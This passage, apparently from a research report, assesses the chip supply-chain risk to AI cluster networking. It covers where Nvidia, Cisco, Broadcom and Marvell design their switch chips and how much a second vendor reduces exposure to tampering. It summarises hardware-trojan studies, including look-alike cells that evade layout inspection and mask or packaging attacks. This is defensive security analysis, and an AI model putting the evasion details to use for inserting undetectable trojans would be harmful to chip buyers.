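Changing vendor may not change the city where the wafers are made. TSMC runs both its 4-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes in Tainan, so if Quantum-X800 is a 4-nanometer chip, a buyer who replaced it with the 3-nanometer Tomahawk 6 or G300 might still depend on wafers from there.

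A few choices outside the table would change its lower rows. Broadcom's Jericho switches contain HBM, so they add a memory maker. Nvidia's Groq racks add Samsung, which makes the processors that connect directly to one another. Intel may be making chips for Amazon or Google, and if those chips go into use, it would become a foundry for that company's network.

### Do the rival design teams share a country?

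Israel appears in four of the five columns, and the evidence is strongest for Nvidia. Globes' *Nvidia’s advantage is in connectivity born in Israel* (January 2026) quotes Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang as saying that four of the six chips the company develops came from Israel. He very probably meant Rubin's four network chips, but he didn't name them, so each chip's grade remains "reported". Nvidia's development center in Israel has more than 5,000 employees, and Huang put staff turnover there at 1 to 2 percent.

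CTech's *Nvidia’s Israeli networking business is booming, and so is its economic footprint* estimates that about 70 percent of Nvidia's networking business relies on technology from Mellanox and the Israeli centers. This is a rough guess based on Mellanox's history and where the network engineers work, because Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown by country. The estimate is consistent with important parts being designed elsewhere, such as Spectrum-4's SerDes.

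The evidence for Cisco is also fairly strong. Its job advertisement *Senior Asic Design* describes a Silicon One team in Caesarea that works on architecture, hardware code, verification and final sign-off. Cisco also advertises layout and package design jobs there, so Caesarea has teams for nearly every step before fabrication. An older article, *Israel seen as major player as global chip war intensifies*, describes Amazon and Microsoft as developing data-center network chips in Israel too.

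Marvell is a counterexample. Its chief technology officer, Noam Mizrahi, said in Ynetnews' *Marvell’s Israeli CTO* that the company does not develop any product at only one location. Its largest development center is in Santa Clara, California, and its second largest is in India. About 500 of its roughly 8,000 employees work in Israel.

Company-wide staff numbers can still mislead about a single chip, because a small share of the staff can do most of the work on it. Globes' *Marvell unveils optical communications chip developed in Israel* reports that more than 80 percent of the engineers on a new Marvell chip came from its Israeli centers. That chip is for optical links and isn't a switch ASIC.

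The same caution applies to Broadcom, whose design site for Tomahawk is unknown. Broadcom has 33,000 employees, with 49 percent in North America, 36 percent in Asia, and 15 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so at most about 5,000 can be in Israel. That makes an Israeli origin unlikely for most Broadcom products, but a buyer can't tell from these figures who designed Tomahawk. AMD's network chips come from Pensando, which started in California.

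The observation therefore holds for Nvidia and Cisco, and probably for Broadcom's Jericho, but not for the whole market. A buyer who wants designs from more than one country could probably get them by adding AMD NICs, and perhaps Marvell or Broadcom switches.

Rival teams working in the same country don't have access to each other's files, so an insider at Nvidia can't edit the code of a Cisco chip. But the teams share a labor market, and some of their senior engineers have worked for several of the companies. According to Ynetnews' *Astera Labs opens Israel design center to boost AI connectivity development*, two of the people behind Astera's new center are Guy Azrad, who ran Marvell's Ethernet switching division and then led chip design at Google, and a colleague named Bukspan, who spent more than 20 years at Mellanox and Nvidia. Engineers who change jobs take knowledge of their old employer's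 designs with them, which could help an attacker, but they normally lose access to its systems.

The teams are also all exposed to events in Israel. Hamas held an engineer from Nvidia's Spectrum team hostage for about two years, according to Globes. A wider disruption could delay the next generation of chips from several vendors at once. It would affect chips already in production less, because the foundry has the masks.

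The five networks in the table are more alike in their exposure to government pressure than in where their chips are designed. Israel could make demands of the teams on its territory, but Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, AMD and Amazon all have their headquarters in the United States.

### What a second vendor changes

A simple calculation shows how much shared factories matter. Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of getting into any one design house, a 1 percent chance for a foundry and a 1 percent chance for a packager. Suppose also that these chances are independent, and that an attacker who gets in can alter every chip the company handles. Nobody has measured these chances, so only the differences between the results are meaningful.

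With one vendor, the chips are safe only if the attacker fails at all three companies. The chance of that is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9605, so the buyer has a 3.95 percent chance of being exposed.

Now suppose the buyer has two vendors that use the same foundry and the same packager.

- The attacker gets into at least one of the two factories with a chance of 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent, and then reaches both vendors' chips.
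- If both factories are safe, the attacker reaches both vendors only by getting into both design houses, which has a chance of 0.02² = 0.04 percent.
- The chance of reaching both vendors is therefore 0.0199 + 0.9801 × 0.0004 = 2.03 percent.
- The chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.9801 × 0.98² = 5.87 percent.

If the two vendors use separate factories, the attacker has an independent 3.95 percent chance of reaching each vendor. The chance of reaching both is 0.0395² = 0.16 percent, and the chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.9605² = 7.74 percent.

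Adding a second vendor that uses the same factories cuts the chance of losing everything by about half, from 3.95 to 2.03 percent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the factories. A second vendor with separate factories would cut the chance to about a twenty-fifth of the original 3.95 percent. Either choice raises the chance that the attacker reaches some of the chips.

The benefit also depends on how the buyer combines the vendors. In a cluster with Cisco switches and Nvidia NICs, every packet between racks passes through both companies' chips, so an attacker who wants to corrupt data needs to compromise only one of them. The relevant figure is 5.87 percent, worse than the 3.95 percent for an all-Nvidia network.

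An operator benefits from a second vendor only if it runs both vendors' switches side by side. For example, it could build four of a NIC's eight parallel planes with one vendor's switches and four with the other's. If one vendor's switches failed, the cluster would lose half its bandwidth but could keep running.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 white paper from the US standards agency NIST, provides some support for treating the design house as a greater risk than the manufacturer. In it, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues rate the threat of a hardware trojan from 0 to 10. The rating is 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that integrates the design's parts all conspire, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows which rare input would make a good trigger, while a manufacturer has to add circuits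 to a finished layout, which makes them easier to detect. The scale only ranks threats, so the drops of four and two points don't show that the designer poses exactly twice the risk.

Rekhi and colleagues also say that an attacker can insert a trojan into a chip's circuits only before packaging. If the packager's chance is set to zero, the exposure with one vendor falls to 2.98 percent, and the chance of reaching both vendors when two share a foundry falls to 1.04 percent. Zero may be too low, because a packager could still swap in a different die or add a part.

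### Does one attack on a foundry reach every customer?

The 2.03 percent figure depends on the assumption that an attacker inside a shared factory reaches both vendors' chips. A good objection is that Tomahawk 6, the G300 and Spectrum-6 all have different masks, so an attacker at TSMC would have to alter each product separately, and finding the right circuits in one chip would help little with the next. Each additional alteration would also give colleagues another chance to notice.

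Research suggests that even one such attack is hard. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, fixed weaknesses in chip layouts while three experts acted as attackers. It calls inserting circuits during fabrication the most versatile kind of attack, but also challenging for both attackers and defenders.

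A foundry's customers can share staff, software and file systems as well as a building. An insider who prepares mask data may handle several companies' layouts. The software for this work changes the shapes in every layout so that they print correctly, so a corrupted version could affect all of them. Dorschel and colleagues list as a possible attacker someone who breaks into the foundry's file storage or the portal through which customers submit designs. If vendors also share a test flow, a compromised tester could approve altered chips from several of them or steal the keys it writes into the chips.

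Both arguments can be partly right. An attacker with shared access could use much the same method to steal keys, copy layouts or ruin wafers across many customers, but a trojan that waits for a signal and then leaks model weights needs separate design work for each chip. The table shows how the result depends on the share of factory attacks that reach both vendors.

| Share of factory attacks that reach both vendors | Chance the attacker reaches both | Chance the attacker reaches at least one |
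|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 7.74% |
| One in ten | 0.34% | 7.56% |
| Half | 1.09% | 6.81% |
| All | 2.03% | 5.87% |

For the one-in-ten row, each factory's 1 percent chance splits into a 0.1 percent chance of an attack on both vendors and a 0.9 percent chance of an attack on each one alone. The chance of an attack on both vendors at at least one of the two factories is 1 − 0.999² = 0.20 percent. If neither factory has such an attack, the chance that the attacker reaches any given vendor is 1 − 0.98 × 0.991² = 3.76 percent. The total chance that the attacker reaches both vendors is 0.0020 + 0.998 × 0.0376² = 0.34 percent.

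If attacks at the factory are mostly specific to one product, two vendors that share TSMC are almost as independent as two vendors with separate foundries. The same assumption lowers the risk much less for a buyer who runs both InfiniBand and Ethernet switches from Nvidia, because a corrupt insider at the design house might reach both switch lines. The chance of losing both is then about 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0199² = 2.04 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for two vendors. Changing vendor is therefore much more useful against targeted trojans than changing protocol.

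This reasoning applies only to tampering, since a stoppage at TSMC in Taiwan would affect nearly every vendor at once.

### Can an inspector find an altered chip?

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues report a blind test they ran in 2023 on four chips made with 90- to 28-nanometer processes. A red team made ten small changes to each chip's design files, and a blue team had to find them. The red team changed the files because nobody can rewire a finished chip, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. This was a reasonable substitute because the blue team only looked for differences between chip and design.

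The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip to photograph its lowest layer. Its software then compared each standard cell with the design. The software looked for vertical contacts where the design had only filler, since these would indicate an added logic cell. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the same cell type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
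| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. An early slide in its presentation lists six added and four replaced cells per chip, but the detailed results list four added and six replaced. The false alarms total 517, which Ruhr University Bochum rounds to 500. Dust and debris affected 161 cells.

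These chips were tiny compared with a switch ASIC. Photographing the examined 0.962 square millimeters of the 28-nanometer chip took 36 hours. At that pace, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, for an 800-square-millimeter die. If false alarms rose in proportion to area, the software would raise about 300,000. Faster microscopes and cleaner rooms would help, but the cells in a 3-nanometer chip are much smaller and need sharper images.

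In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues published a method that catches all 40 changes in the same images. But the red team had chosen its replacement cells at random, and a skilled attacker would choose ones that are harder to detect. In all four cell libraries, the researchers found cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in the images. The 28-nanometer library was the worst, with five pairs that their method couldn't tell apart. Better microscopes wouldn't fully solve this, because the contacts in such cells are in the same places.

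Design houses can make any replacement visible by setting their layout software not to use the look-alike cells. In a 28-nanometer test design, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to be more common at finer nodes, but neither team examined a chip below 28 nanometers, so detection rates for N5 and N3 are unknown.

A cluster owner couldn't carry out this inspection alone, because it requires the chip's layout. Without the layout, an inspector can compare chips with each other, but this won't reveal altered masks, because every chip made from them will have the same alteration.

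An inspector who has the chip's layout may need to destroy only one chip to find altered masks, since every chip made with them contains the change. A substitution during packaging is harder to find because it may affect only a few chips. If an attacker had swapped 1 percent of a cluster's switch chips, an inspector who destroyed ten of them would have about a 90 percent chance of missing every swapped one (0.99¹⁰).

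Electrical screening avoids destroying chips. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, external power measurements can screen chips without knowledge of their design. These measurements are worse than imaging at locating an inserted circuit and may need larger samples to limit false alarms. A large buyer could measure every chip and send only those with unusual readings for imaging.

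### Has anyone proved a case?

No one appears to have publicly proved that a commercial switch ASIC, NIC or DPU contained a trojan in its silicon. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that there were no publicly documented cases of malicious implants, and that hardware companies are more secretive than software companies. SecurityWeek also found no proven hardware trojans, although it mentions speculation that a kill switch disabled Syrian radar during an Israeli air strike in 2007. Both statements are probably several years old.

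In the best-known allegation about data-center hardware, Bloomberg reported in October 2018 that someone had added a tiny chip to Supermicro server boards at the factory. Government security agencies on both sides of the Atlantic said they could find no evidence of it, according to New Electronics' *Trust no-one*. Even if the report was true, the attacker added a part to the board and did not alter the existing chips.

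The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that chips are safe, because few people outside the chip companies have the layouts needed to check.

Attackers also have easier options than altering masks. The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) describes routers shipped from the manufacturer with malicious firmware that let outsiders take full control without a password. One of the two implants was exposed on 203 internet-connected devices. Data-center switches and NICs also run firmware. Vendors differ more in their firmware and board assembly than in their foundries, so changing vendor may protect a buyer better against this kind of tampering than against an attack at TSMC.
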